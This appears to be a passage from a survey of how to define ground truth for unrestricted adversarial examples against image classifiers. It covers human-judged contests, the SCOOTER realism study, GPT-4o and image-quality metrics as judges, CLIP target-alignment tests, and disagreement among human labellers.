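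Unlike a list of symmetries, these pairs specify both which changes to ignore and which should matter, and they do not require a formula for similarity. But each pair gives information about only one place in the input space, so a model may learn a shortcut that works for the edits it has seen. Producing pairs is also slow. The automated digit attack took minutes per image, and people then had to confirm which images had changed. Balanced training for text and the reward-model method Crome generate their pairs automatically, but a faulty edit then trains the model to treat a change incorrectly.

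### No bound, with people judging each case

If people judge every altered input, there is no need to limit how far the attacker can move it from the original. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in 2018 that the attacker's real situation should set the rules instead. For example, someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything, while people who stream pirated boxing matches only have to keep them watchable. This approach requires the designer to describe what the attacker wants and can do.

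Brown and colleagues turned the idea into a contest the same year. Defenders submit classifiers, and attackers may submit any image whose correct label is clear to people. The attackers win if the classifier makes a confident mistake. The classifier may decline to answer, but it must also handle ordinary images well, so a defender cannot win with one that always declines.

A later framework defines success more narrowly. In Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, an altered image counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

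1. The most common human label is the same as for the original.
2. The classifier, which labelled the original correctly, now gives a different answer.
3. People's average rating of how real the altered image looks is close to their average rating of real images.

To test the third condition, 346 people each rated 50 real and 50 altered ImageNet photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers treated the average ratings as equivalent if they differed by at most 0.2. They tested six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Three of the attacks recolour images, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

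| Attack | Type | Success against network | Rating of real images | Rating of altered images | Altered images that GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 89% |
| cAdv | colour | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 29% |
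| ACA | diffusion | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 61% |

None of the attacks was close to imperceptible. Even AdvPP, the most convincing one, had a gap of 1.1 points, more than five times the permitted difference. The most successful attack against the network was also the easiest for people to spot.

The study measured whether images looked modified, not what they showed, so it did not test the first condition. This matters especially for ACA, which creates new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. If one of these images no longer shows the original object, the network's changed answer may be correct.

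The third condition matters only for some attackers. Someone streaming a pirated match, for example, does not need the picture to look unmodified. An image that fails this condition can still expose a real error, so an attack with a low realism rating may still be harmful.

### Another model as the judge

Fazlija and colleagues estimate that testing one attack on people costs about £215, while having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the images costs at most about $5. GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs positively and flagged most of the altered images from four attacks. It did worst on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest, missing 71% of the images. More recent models may do better, but researchers would still have to check them against people on each new kind of attack.

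Automatic measures of image quality were a worse substitute. The combined score from eight measures ranked Natural Color Fool first and put AdvPP and ACA last, almost the reverse of the human ranking. The measure TOPIQ matched human ratings best, but its correlation with ratings of individual images rarely exceeded 0.3.

The problem is worse when the judge is the model under attack. CLIP and similar models place images and text in a shared space, where a photograph of a dog should lie close to the words "a dog". An attacker can change a photograph until it lies close to some other text, then claim, based on the similarity score, that the picture has taken on the new meaning. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, 2026) tests whether an independent network's output supports that claim.

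They used an ordinary ResNet-50 to measure how much each altered image's score for the target class rose relative to its scores for the other classes. They then subtracted the average rise for 16 randomly chosen classes, so that a general disturbance would not count. For comparison, blending an image half and half with a real photograph of the target gave a value of 5.37. The table shows averages for changes of up to 64/255. FARE and TeCoA are adversarially trained versions of CLIP.

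| Attacked model | Similarity to target, by its own score | Evidence from the judge | Target among the judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.38 | 3.40 | 18.0% |
| TeCoA | 0.32 | 5.24 | 29.3% |

Among these three models, the one with the highest similarity score gave the weakest independent evidence. Across six models, similarity and independent evidence were not consistently related. A different attack on ordinary CLIP raised the similarity from 0.49 to 0.63 but lowered the judge's evidence from 0.75 to 0.61.

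Within a single robust model, images with a larger rise in similarity tended to give the judge more evidence, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51, compared with about zero for ordinary CLIP. This somewhat supports using a robust network's prediction as a stand-in for the oracle, as oracle-aligned training does. But at 16/255, the radius used in that training, the target reached the judge's top five for only 8% to 14% of the images made with robust models. Yang and Zhou did not ask people what they saw, so their results concern only whether one network's judgement carries over to another.

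### Whose judgement, and for which task

Even with unlimited human labelling, the designer would have to decide what to do when people disagree. Suppose 51 of 100 people see a cat in an altered image and 49 see a dog. The SCOOTER definition takes the most common answer, so the correct label is "cat", but it would be "dog" if two people changed their minds. Under the 70% rule in the digit study, the image would have no agreed label. Brown and colleagues' contest would exclude it, and Addepalli and colleagues place no requirement on such images. A designer could also train the classifier to predict the split, or to decline to answer.

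The choice of people also matters. SCOOTER's participants had a median age of 29, and South Africans were over-represented. The researchers screened out colour-blind people, whom they expected to miss many of the changes. This makes sense in a study of recoloured photographs, but it means the oracle represents people with normal colour vision.

An image can also have more than one reasonable label. Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of 16/255 makes a photograph of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Both "cat" and "shower curtain" are ImageNet classes. Whether the classifier should change its answer depends on whether it is meant to find animals or recognise patterned fabric.

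Rotation raises the same issue for digits. The digit study treated rotations of up to 20 degrees as harmless, but turning a 6 upside down makes a 9. Kamath and colleagues tested rotations of up to 180 degrees on both MNIST and photographs, and counted every unchanged prediction as a success. By that measure, a perfect network would have to call the upside-down 6 a "6". That would be wrong for a program that reads house numbers, but a program that only checks whether a form contains handwriting should give the same answer after the rotation.
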